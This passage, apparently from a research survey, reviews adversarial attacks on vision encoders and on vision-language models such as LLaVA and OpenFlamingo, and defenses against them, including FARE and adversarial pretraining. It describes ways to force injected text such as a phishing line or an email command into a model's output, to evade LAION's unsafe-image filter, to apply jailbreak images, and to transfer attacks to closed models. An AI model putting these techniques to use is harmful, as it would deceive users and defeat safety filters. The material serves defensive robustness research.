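| The two CLIP encoders and DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| SWAG ViT-B/16 (trained to predict hashtags) | 70.3% | 71.7% |

A successful transfer attack also puts an upper bound on the attacked model's white-box robustness, so the large DINOv2 model has a robust accuracy of at most 2.5% on this task at 16/255. That budget is sixteen times the one that breaks CLIP, so the result is weak evidence about which model is more fragile at 1/255. The choice of head made almost no difference here because the attack targets the embedding, which both heads use.

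The head mattered much more in *Backbone is All You Need*, a 2026 paper on detectors of AI-generated images that use a frozen encoder. Attacks on the encoder's output features alone had limited success against these detectors, while attacks computed through a linear layer on top of the features worked much better. Even so, ordinary white-box PGD never succeeded more than 62% of the time against the detector built on DINOv2, which the paper attributes to the stability of DINOv2's features. Telling real images from synthetic ones is a two-class task that may depend on features unrelated to the object shown, so DINOv2 could be robust on this task and still be vulnerable in object recognition.

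### SigLIP and newer encoders

*Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) compares CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and an encoder trained on ImageNet by connecting each to the same language model, Vicuna-7B. SigLIP did slightly better than CLIP under the weaker attacks, and both did noticeably better than the other two. Under PGD, the model with CLIP correctly answered 31.7% of questions about everyday photographs, compared with 25.2% for the model with DINOv2. On questions from blind users about their own photographs, the model with DINOv2 did better, answering 10.6% correctly compared with 8.7% for the model with CLIP.

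The paper suggests that CLIP and SigLIP benefit from training on a wider range of web images. They also learned from text, which may make their features easier for a language model to use and raise scores with or without an attack. The order is the opposite of what DINOv2's stable features would suggest, so the two papers on DINOv2 don't support a general ranking of objectives.

White-box results at small perturbation budgets are hard to find for SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and Meta's Perception Encoder. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tests four SigLIP 2 encoders among its 22 models, but on written words, ImageNet-A and "natural language-induced adversarial examples", none of which are gradient attacks within a small budget.

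### Attacks on image similarity

Similarity tests compare image embeddings with each other, so they need no class head. In a common test, people see a reference image and two others and choose the one that looks more like the reference. A program selects the image whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity to that of the reference, and its accuracy is the share of cases in which its selection matches the human choice. Such a measure of similarity is called a perceptual metric.

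*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* applies this test to CLIP and the original DINO, both with a ViT-B/16 architecture. The attacker changes the reference image by up to 4/255, using 100 steps of Auto-PGD. The test sets are NIGHTS, which contains detailed synthetic images, and BAPPS, which contains small, distorted patches of real images.

| Encoder | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
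|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| CLIP | 85.1% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| DINO, adversarially fine-tuned | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |
| CLIP, adversarially fine-tuned | 90.6% | 71.5% | 74.1% | 19.3% |

Guessing would score 50%, and both original encoders score close to zero, so the attacker controls nearly all of their answers. DINO was trained without a text encoder or negative pairs, so neither is necessary for this failure. With scores this low, we can't tell which encoder takes a larger perturbation to fool. The encoders also differ in training data as well as objective, since DINO was trained on ImageNet and this CLIP on two billion image-text pairs from the web.

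Both encoders became about equally robust after fine-tuning on ImageNet at 4/255 with FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues. They also matched human judgments more often on unaltered images, although adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. The paper's explanation is that robust training suppresses fragile features that have little to do with what an image means to a person. DINOv2 improved in the same way.

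The improvement on clean images did not extend to every task. In another test, the paper used nearest neighbors among labeled images to detect pornography. Before an attack, the fine-tuned DINO recognized 84.4% of unsafe images, compared with 86.8% for the original. An attacker who knew the encoder but not the labeled images then changed each image by up to 8/255 so that it would pass as safe. Under this attack, the original DINO recognized 12.7% and the fine-tuned one 67.1%. Fine-tuning raised the rate under attack from 4.2% to 75.0% for a CLIP with a ConvNeXt architecture.

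The paper also attacked the filter that LAION, a nonprofit that publishes web-scale training sets, used to remove unsafe images from its data. The filter is a small classifier on CLIP embeddings. At 8/255, its detection rate fell from 99.6% to 28.2% when the attacker knew only the encoder, and to zero when the attacker also knew the classifier.

In a further experiment, the researchers started from a noisy gray image and adjusted its pixels until its embedding matched that of a chosen photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result looked like noise, which shows that the model can give a photograph and a meaningless pattern nearly the same embedding. With the fine-tuned version, the photograph's objects, colors and even small details such as text reappeared.

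### What a controlled comparison needs

To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would have to train one architecture on the same images, with the same augmentations and for the same time, and change only the loss. Captions make this harder, since CLIP and SigLIP learn from text that DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder don't use. All the encoders would then have to be attacked with the same procedure, either directly on the embeddings or through heads trained in the same way. The perturbation budgets should start well below 1/255, or the tests should measure the smallest successful perturbation, because encoders can't be compared if all their scores are near zero.

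The CIFAR experiment by Gupta and colleagues comes closest to a controlled comparison of pretraining objectives, but it is small and leaves out text, self-distillation and pixel reconstruction. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 models and found that attacks succeeded at similar average rates against self-supervised and contrastive models, but the attacks were visible and the models differed in data and size. Fang and colleagues controlled the data much better by training an image-only model and a CLIP model on the same Flickr photographs, but they tested only natural shifts. Attacking such pairs would be a next step that needs relatively few resources.

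### Adversarial training during pretraining

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, kept CLIP's contrastive loss and changed the images it sees. For each batch, an attacker perturbs the images to make them match the wrong captions, and the image encoder learns to find the right ones anyway:

$$\min_{\theta^{I}}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(x+\delta,\,y).$$

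$\theta^{I}$ stands for the weights of the image encoder, $x$ for the images and $y$ for their captions. The text encoder was pretrained on unaltered data, and its weights stayed fixed. The training pairs came from DataComp-1B, a public web collection, with half the captions replaced by model-generated ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues also trained the network to generate captions, because this improved both clean and robust accuracy in early experiments.

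Adversarial training is expensive because each attack step needs its own pass through the network. They kept the cost down by training mostly on small images, with few attack steps:

| Stage | Image width | PGD steps | Budget | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 pixels | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

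To estimate the savings, suppose each attack step takes one forward and backward pass, the weight update takes one more, and the computation per pass grows with the number of image patches. Attacking the images then multiplies the computation for this schedule by about 3.5. But because most of the images are small, the whole run takes only about 1.3 times as much computation as ordinary training on the same number of images at 224 pixels. The final model, a ViT-H/14 called ΔCLIP, took about a week to train on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

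For comparison, they tested OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and two versions of it adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet at 4/255, one with FARE and the other with TeCoA, Mao and colleagues' method, which trains on class descriptions. The white-box evaluation used AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD attacks at 4/255, with 100 steps each, on 1,000 images per dataset. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack.

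| Encoder | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Stanford Cars | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, 336-pixel input | 76.6% / 0% | 71.7% / 0% | 79.4% / 0% | 61.4% / 0% |
| CLIP fine-tuned with FARE | 70.8% / 35.4% | 43.9% / 9.7% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 18.2% / 11.1% |
| CLIP fine-tuned with TeCoA | 74.9% / 42.5% | 39.6% / 13.1% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 22.5% / 6.5% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% / 60.0% | 63.3% / 42.9% | 91.7% / 88.0% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

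ΔCLIP's 60.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet is strong evidence that matching images with texts does not by itself prevent robustness. The fine-tuned encoders have respectable robust accuracy on ImageNet but lose much more accuracy on other datasets. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on ImageNet alone overfits to it, whereas ΔCLIP was trained on many kinds of attacked images.

The models in their comparison differ in more than the timing of adversarial training. ΔCLIP is larger than the others, takes larger images than the fine-tuned ones, and was trained on different data with an extra captioning loss. The web data explains some of its lead on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, since an ordinary ViT-L/14 trained on 400 million public image-text pairs from the web scored 89.6% on it without an attack.

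Model size alone is unlikely to explain the result on ImageNet. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had fine-tuned a ViT-H/14 with FARE and measured 48.4% with the same two attacks at 2/255, half the perturbation budget. The models also differ in data, image size and training budget, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from attacking images throughout pretraining.

The loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training is also uncertain. ΔCLIP scores only 1.8 points below OpenAI's model on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-A it scores 46.1% against 77.5%. Part of that gap comes from OpenAI's private data, because the ViT-L/14 trained on public pairs scored 46.5% there without adversarial training. Measuring the loss fairly would require a ViT-H/14 trained on the same data and schedule without attacks, which *Double Visual Defense* doesn't include among its baselines.

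EuroSAT, the set of satellite images, is an exception to the gains. ΔCLIP's accuracy under attack there was 5.0%, less than half the FARE model's, although ΔCLIP classified about twice as many unaltered images correctly.

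## Vision-language models built on CLIP: LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo pass the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model, which describes the picture or answers questions about it. Both models use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with its weights unchanged. Perturbations of 1/255 can ruin OpenFlamingo's captions, and slightly larger ones let an attacker make either model output a sentence of the attacker's choice. Replacing the encoder with a version fine-tuned on attacked images stops these targeted attacks when the perturbations are no larger than those used in training. Attacks that only aim to spoil the output still reduce the models' caption scores by more than half at 4/255.

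### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA-1.5-7B uses the version of ViT-L/14 that takes 336 × 336 pixel images. The encoder cuts the image into 24 × 24 = 576 patches, and a linear layer turns the 588 color values of each patch into a vector. A stack of transformer layers then mixes information among these vectors. Zero-shot classification uses only the last layer's class token, but LLaVA uses the patch vectors from the second-to-last layer.

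A small network called the projector converts each patch vector to the size the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna-7B, is derived from Meta's Llama and has about seven billion parameters. It receives the converted vectors with the user's question and generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LLaVA's developers first trained the projector on captioned images, then trained the projector and Vicuna together on instructions and questions about images. The CLIP encoder stayed frozen throughout, so anyone who downloads CLIP has the exact weights that process LLaVA's images.

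OpenFlamingo, an open version of the earlier model Flamingo, connects the same encoder to a different language model, MPT-7B. Its extra cross-attention layers add information from the image vectors to the text representations.

In both models the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $q$ about an image $x$ has the form

$$p(y\mid x,q)=\prod_{l} p\big(y_l \mid y_{<l},\,q,\,\phi(x)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder, $y_l$ the answer's $l$-th token and $y_{<l}$ the tokens before it. The image appears only as $\phi(x)$. If an attacker gives a photograph of a horse the same encoder output as a photograph of a pizza, the language model computes the same probabilities for both, whatever the question. The later parts of the model have no second view of the pixels with which to correct the error, and their developers trained them only on the embeddings of ordinary images.

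Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured how much of the distortion from an attack remains after LLaVA's projector. They compared the projected vectors of attacked images with those of the originals. The cosine similarity was about 0.53 with the ordinary CLIP encoder and about 0.95 in a version of LLaVA that they trained to be robust.

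### Attacking the encoder or the output text

The label-free attack uses only the encoder, so the attacker doesn't need the question or a copy of the language model. But the attacker can't directly control the resulting text, and may move the embedding in directions that barely affect the language model's output.

An end-to-end attack works on the answer itself. To spoil a correct caption $y$, the attacker maximizes its negative log-likelihood:

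$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\sum_{l}\log p\big(y_l\mid y_{<l},\,q,\,x+\delta\big).$$

To force a chosen sentence $\hat{y}$, the attacker replaces $y$ with $\hat{y}$ and minimizes the same sum. Each step backpropagates through the whole language model, the projector and the encoder. This takes far more computation than attacking the encoder alone, but the gradient reflects which changes in the embedding affect the text.

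Schlarmann and colleagues found evidence that even end-to-end attacks work largely through the encoder. They computed attacked photographs on one model and tested them on the other. They scored captions with CIDEr, which counts the words and short phrases that a caption shares with human captions and gives more weight to rare ones. CIDEr has no fixed maximum, and good models score above 100 on COCO, a set of everyday photographs. Human captions assigned to the wrong photographs score about 3.

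LLaVA scored 115.5 on unaltered COCO images, 3.1 on images attacked at 4/255 using LLaVA itself, and 25.5 on images attacked using OpenFlamingo. OpenFlamingo fell from 79.7 to 8.3 on images attacked using LLaVA and to 1.1 on images attacked using OpenFlamingo itself. The two models share the encoder but neither the language model nor the layers that connect it, so the damage that transfers must come mostly from the encoder. The gap between 25.5 and 3.1 suggests that each attack is also partly specific to the model used to compute it.

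### OpenFlamingo under perturbations of 1/255

Earlier work on attacking such models mostly studied users who try to elicit harmful text, often with large perturbations. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, considered an honest user who is given an image that someone else has altered. Here the perturbation has to be invisible, because the user would otherwise distrust the image.

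Researchers attacked OpenFlamingo with full access to its weights, using 500 steps of Auto-PGD on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. The datasets included OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, and VizWiz, which contains questions from blind people about their own photographs.

| Dataset | Measure | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | CIDEr | 84.0 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
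| Flickr30k captions | CIDEr | 59.6 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| OK-VQA | accuracy | 34.7% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| VizWiz | accuracy | 17.9% | 3.1% | 2.1% |

At 4/255, the model's COCO captions scored lower than human captions assigned to the wrong photographs. Even at 1/255, the model often produced fluent descriptions of something else. It captioned a plate of Japanese food as Serena Williams and her husband at an inauguration, and a banana drink as "A pug in an onion." A user who can't see the picture well would not know that anything was wrong.

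OpenFlamingo can also take a few captioned example images before the one it has to describe. With four examples, its COCO score rose to 94.6 on unaltered images. When the attacker altered only the final image, by up to 1/255, the score fell to 11.3, so the clean examples gave almost no protection.

Forcing OpenFlamingo to produce an exact sentence took more attack steps than degrading its captions. On 100 COCO images at 1/255, ten steps cut the CIDEr score roughly in half but never produced the target caption. The success rate was 12% after 100 steps, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. Testing with only a few steps would therefore have made OpenFlamingo look much safer against targeted attacks than it is.

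Longer sentences are harder to force because the attack has to get every token right. With 500 steps and no example images, "Please reset your password" appeared in the output for 52% of images at 1/255 and for all of them at 4/255. An eight-word claim about vaccine side effects appeared for 4% at 1/255 and 84% at 4/255. If the attacker could also alter the example images, the password message appeared 86% of the time at 1/255.

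### Fine-tuning with class texts: TeCoA

One defense is to fine-tune CLIP's encoder on attacked images and leave the rest of the vision-language model alone. TeCoA, the method of Mao and colleagues, treats CLIP as an ImageNet classifier and trains it on the worst perturbation that an attack can find:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_{y_i}))}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}.$$

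Here $\psi$ is the fixed text encoder, $t_k$ is the description of class $k$, and $y_i$ is the correct class of image $x_i$. The inner maximization runs PGD to find an adversarial image $z$. The outer minimization changes the vision encoder so that $z$ still matches the description of its correct class.

Schlarmann and colleagues identified two reasons why fine-tuning with this loss can damage a vision-language model. First, the loss involves only ImageNet's 1,000 class descriptions, so training may distort the embeddings of anything those descriptions don't cover. Second, the loss depends only on cosines. If fine-tuning doubled the length of an image's embedding, the loss would stay the same, but the embedding would no longer have the length that the rest of the model learned to process. Retraining the connecting layers could fix the second problem, but would require extra computation.

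### Fine-tuning toward the original embedding: FARE

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) uses neither labels nor the text encoder. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, and solves

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The new encoder has to give an attacked image the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. The clean image $x_i$ also lies within the budget, so the inner maximum is at least as large as the clean distance:

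$$\big\|\phi(x_i)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2\ \le\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2 .$$

If training makes the right-hand side small, the embedding stays near its original position with or without an attack. The projector and language model then receive nearly the same input they were trained on, so the encoder can be replaced without retraining anything else.

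This argument has a gap for LLaVA. Schlarmann and colleagues computed the loss only on the class token, but LLaVA uses patch vectors from an earlier layer, which the loss does not directly constrain. Including all the tokens took more memory and computation and brought no improvement in their early experiments, so the class token seems to be enough in practice.

The table gives the mean squared distance from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, measured on 500 ImageNet images. The number in each name is the training budget, so FARE-4 is FARE trained at 4/255.

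| Encoder | Clean image | Image attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA-2 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| TeCoA-4 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE-2 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| FARE-4 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

An attack adds little to the distance between TeCoA-4's embeddings and the original CLIP embeddings that LLaVA was trained on. TeCoA-4's embeddings are therefore fairly stable, but they differ from the original ones even without an attack. FARE-4's embeddings start much closer to the original ones and stay closer under attack.

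Fine-tuning took two passes over ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that this took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

### Captions and answers with the three encoders

To test the encoders, Schlarmann and colleagues built a stronger end-to-end attack than the one from 2023. It runs 100 steps of Auto-PGD against each of five human captions in turn and stops attacking an image once its score falls sharply. A final, more precise run attacks the remaining images. For questions, the attack targets the five most common answers and also tries to force the outputs "Maybe" and "Word".

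The choice of attack matters most for defended models. With FARE-4 as OpenFlamingo's vision encoder, the older attack lowered the CIDEr score on 200 COCO images to 55.6 with perturbations of up to 4/255, while the new attack lowered it to 21.7. The new attack also took 40 minutes on average, compared with about five hours for the older one.

The next table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores with each encoder. VQAv2 consists of general questions about photographs and is scored by accuracy. The scores under attack use 500 images per dataset.

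| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA-2 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

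FARE's lead under attack on COCO comes from its higher clean caption score. At 4/255, FARE-4 and TeCoA-4 both keep 40% of their own clean score. On VQAv2, TeCoA-4 does slightly better than FARE-4 under attack despite its lower clean accuracy. FARE's advantage therefore comes mainly from preserving LLaVA's clean performance, and less from resisting attacks better.

The pattern is similar in OpenFlamingo, where the COCO score fell from 79.7 to 1.1 at 4/255 with the original encoder and from 74.1 to 22.8 with FARE-4. Even with FARE-4, an attacker with access to all the weights can still cut LLaVA's caption score by about 60% at 4/255, the budget used to train FARE-4.

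Adversarial images computed using the original CLIP encoder lose their effect when the target model uses a robust encoder instead. On images computed against OpenFlamingo, LLaVA scored 108.8 with the FARE-4 encoder and 25.5 with the original CLIP. This test covers only attackers who don't know that the encoder has been replaced.

### Forcing LLaVA to output a chosen sentence

For the targeted attack, Schlarmann and colleagues chose six target strings, including a website link, an insult, advice to sell stocks and a command that would make an assistant send an email. They tested each string on 25 images, using 10,000 steps of Auto-PGD, and counted an attack as successful only if the output contained the exact string.

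| Encoder in LLaVA | Success at 2/255 | Success at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100% | 100% |
| TeCoA-2 | 0% | 3.3% |
| FARE-2 | 0% | 2.0% |
| TeCoA-4 | 0% | 0% |
| FARE-4 | 0% | 0% |

With only 500 steps, the attack succeeded 59.3% of the time against the original encoder at 2/255, so the long run was necessary to show how vulnerable that encoder is. Zero successes in 150 attempts is good evidence of protection, but is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. The attack also counts as a failure if the output is false or harmful but doesn't contain the exact string.

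FARE-4 prevents attackers from forcing the model to output a chosen sentence, but it still loses most of its caption quality under untargeted attack. An attacker can make a caption wrong by moving the embedding a short way in any of many directions. Forcing a particular sentence requires a specific and probably much larger movement, and the fine-tuned encoder allows little movement within the perturbation budget.

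Schlarmann and colleagues tested jailbreak images on LLaVA in an experiment they call preliminary. When the images were altered by up to 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 harmful requests using the original encoder, 15 using FARE-4 and 14 using TeCoA-4. With unaltered images, it complied with 12 to 14.

### The loss on ordinary images

On unattacked images, FARE-2 lowers LLaVA's COCO score by 5.6 points and FARE-4 lowers it by 13.1. The proportional loss is larger on TextVQA, where the questions are about text in images. LLaVA's accuracy there falls from 37.1% to 27.6% with FARE-4 and to 20.7% with TeCoA-4.

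LLaVA also mentions absent objects more often when a robust encoder replaces its CLIP encoder. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in the picture, its F1 score (which penalizes both missed and invented objects) fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE-4 and 72.2 with TeCoA-4. Accuracy on science questions that need several steps of reasoning fell less, from 64.5% to 62.3% with FARE-4 and 59.9% with TeCoA-4. The replacement also worked in the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B without retraining, though FARE-2 reduced its COCO score from 119.1 to 111.9.

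Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, looked for the part of the encoder that produces the robustness. They replaced the parts of the original CLIP, from the input onward, with those of a FARE encoder and ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on Caltech256, a set of object photographs. Replacing only the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors, raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention block as well raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little. These accuracies look high, since Schlarmann and colleagues measured 64.1% for the complete FARE-4 encoder at the same budget on a smaller Caltech set. Nie and Zhang's attack may have been weaker, so the order in which robustness appears is more useful than the exact accuracies.

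The first layer of the FARE encoder amplifies low frequencies and suppresses high ones, which fits the earlier finding that small-budget attacks on CLIP work through middle and high frequencies. The first attention block's output depends very little on its input. Its outputs for random photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to its output for a plain white image, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP. A filter that removes fine detail would also remove parts of small letters, which may be why reading text suffers so much, though Nie and colleagues didn't test this.

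On Flowers102, a dataset the encoder wasn't fine-tuned on, replacing the deeper layers lowered accuracy both with and without an attack. Nie and colleagues therefore left all CLIP's weights unchanged and added a blur filter and a fixed attention pattern at the start. Averaged over 16 classification datasets, their version was 10.8 points higher than FARE in clean accuracy and 4.4 points higher in robust accuracy, and it needed 640 times fewer training images.

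Other fine-tuning methods have brought modest gains. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines TeCoA and FARE and reports better results than either alone. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that its method beats FARE at 8/255 by 1.8 CIDEr points on captioning and 1.4 accuracy points on question answering, averaged over several datasets.

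### Larger encoders and adversarial pretraining

Fine-tuning methods like FARE keep the encoder near CLIP's original embedding so that it still fits an existing model. Malik and colleagues argue that this limits how robust the encoder can become, so they instead trained LLaVA-1.5-7B around encoders that had been robust from the start. Because an adversarially trained encoder might still be useless to a language model, they first screened candidates by fitting a linear map from each one's output to CLIP's embedding and measuring zero-shot accuracy under PGD at 1/255. Encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone did poorly, while those adversarially pretrained on image-text pairs from the web kept much of CLIP's zero-shot ability.

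The table shows some of the resulting LLaVA models. The attack has multiple stages, like that of Schlarmann and colleagues, and uses a perturbation budget of 8/255, twice the budget used to train FARE-4. Malik and colleagues fine-tuned their own FARE-4 at 336 pixels to match LLaVA's input.

| Encoder | Adversarial training | COCO, clean | COCO, 8/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
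| CLIP ViT-L/14 | none | 121.3 | 1.6 | 42.9% | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | FARE-4 | 108.7 | 17.9 | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 77.3 | 11.3 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| AdvXL-H | web pairs, then ImageNet labels | 106.3 | 43.9 | 21.0% | 8.1% |
| AdvXL-G | web pairs, then ImageNet labels | 108.4 | 45.3 | 22.6% | 9.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | web pairs | 120.3 | 53.1 | 39.0% | 16.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | web pairs | 122.7 | 57.2 | 42.3% | 17.8% |

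An encoder's size matters much less than how it was trained. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), which also trained LLaVA with the AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G encoders, gives their sizes as 632 million and one billion parameters. The larger one scores 1.4 points higher on COCO under attack. AdvXLCLIP-L, which has the same ViT-L/14 architecture as the FARE encoder, scores 35 points higher than FARE. If Malik and colleagues put the FARE encoder into an already trained LLaVA, as its design allows, the projector and language model never adapted to it, which may explain part of that gap.

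Adversarial training on ImageNet labels after web pretraining seems to hurt. AdvXL-H answers half as many TextVQA questions correctly as AdvXLCLIP-H on clean images, perhaps because training an encoder to classify objects does little to preserve small print. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had shown that FARE also works on ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, but they tested those encoders on classification, not inside a vision-language model.

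### Training the whole model against attacks

Even when the encoder is robust, an end-to-end attacker can still reach a smaller but useful range of embeddings. Malik and colleagues tried to remove this remaining vulnerability by adversarially training the projector and language model during instruction tuning. In each step, they used three iterations of PGD at 4/255 to find a perturbation that raised the loss on the correct answer, then trained the model to give that answer anyway.

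This failed with the ordinary CLIP encoder. The average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and accuracy on questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, while scores under the strong attack at 8/255 stayed near zero. This is probably because the perturbation replaces most of the useful information in the embedding before it reaches the layers being trained. The language model can't recover that information and may learn to rely less on the image.

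Starting from AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial instruction tuning did help:

| LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

These are averages over two captioning datasets and four question datasets. The gain on captions is small compared with the 28.5-point gap between AdvXLCLIP-L and FARE-4 under the same attack, so most of the achievable robustness seems to depend on the encoder. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues also extended adversarial training from pretraining to LLaVA's instruction tuning.

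In some newer vision-language models, the encoder is trained together with the language model, so its weights differ from CLIP's public ones. This makes an attacker's copy of CLIP a less accurate substitute. But ordinary joint training doesn't optimize against worst-case perturbations, so there is no reason to expect it to make the encoder robust to an attacker who has the final weights. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE after such a model is trained, though they didn't test this.

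In the closest experiment, Malik and colleagues let the encoder change during adversarial instruction tuning. Clean scores rose slightly, but the caption score under the strong attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. They conclude that the tuning damages robust features learned in pretraining. Three PGD steps on a comparatively small instruction set may provide less robustness than pretraining on billions of attacked web images. The result comes from one encoder and is only weak evidence about models whose developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model from the beginning.

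Malik and colleagues also repeated the targeted attack, again with 10,000 steps, on 25 COCO images with three target captions each. FARE-4 gave partial protection at 4/255, whereas no attack had succeeded against it in the earlier test. At 8/255 the attacks largely succeeded. The models built on AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed the attacks at both budgets.

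## Transfer from public encoders to closed models

Anyone can download the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA and compute gradients through it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of GPT, Claude or Gemini, so attackers have to craft images on a substitute model and rely on them transferring. Public CLIP encoders work well as substitutes. In 2025 two research groups used them to make GPT-4o describe a picture that the attacker chose instead of the one a person would see. They succeeded 60% to 95% of the time, depending on the attack and the scoring, but much less often on Claude. Both attacks change pixel values by up to 16/255, while a change of 1/255 is enough to defeat CLIP when the attacker has its weights.

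### Why a perturbation carries over

Transfer is easiest when the target contains the public encoder. Images that Schlarmann and colleagues computed on OpenFlamingo also ruined LLaVA's captions, because both models use the same CLIP. In *As firm as their foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues introduced Patch Representation Misalignment, a method that uses only public CLIP vision encoders. Its images fooled more than 20 models built on CLIP, across captioning, question answering, object detection and semantic segmentation (labeling every pixel by what it shows).

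An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a system uses can often guess. Inkawhich and colleagues note that few organizations can train encoders at this scale, and that a handful of models account for most downloads of zero-shot classifiers on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The two main publishers, OpenAI and LAION, both use standard vision transformers, so even a wrong guess is likely to be a similar network.

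When a closed model contains an encoder that nobody outside the company has seen, transfer depends on how similar that encoder is to the public one used for the attack. Developers probably train both on overlapping web images, and encoders that learn from similar images tend to place the same photographs close together. Perturbations can also transfer between encoders trained by different methods. Inkawhich and colleagues computed label-free perturbations of 16/255 on two CLIP encoders, and these reduced the accuracy of SWAG, which learned by predicting hashtags, to 11.0% on pet breeds. They suspect that the features of such models are partly aligned, but left testing this to future work. For closed models it remains a guess, since the companies disclose neither the training images nor the encoder.

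### Matching a target on several encoders

Most transfer attacks on vision-language models choose a target photograph $x_{\text{tar}}$ and push the altered image's embedding toward the target's on $k$ public encoders at once:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[1-\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x_{\text{tar}})\big)\Big].$$

The $f_i$ are the public encoders, called surrogates. An attack on one surrogate can exploit quirks that the target lacks. A perturbation that works on several surrogates has to rely more on what they share.

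A toy calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose that each encoder's gradient is the sum of a part common to all encoders, with length 1, and a private part of length $\rho$ that is unrelated between encoders. Averaging $k$ gradients keeps the common part and shrinks the private part by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. The cosine between the averaged gradient and the hidden target's gradient is then

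$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho^2/k)(1+\rho^2)}}.$$

With $\rho=3$ this is 0.10 for one surrogate, 0.16 for three and 0.25 for sixteen. It stays below 0.32 however many surrogates are averaged, because the target's gradient has a private part too. To a first approximation, a perturbation along the averaged gradient has that fraction of the effect of a perturbation computed on the target itself, so an attack using three surrogates would need about six times the white-box budget to have the same effect. The value of $\rho$ is invented, but the calculation explains why adding surrogates helps with diminishing returns and why transfer attacks use large budgets.

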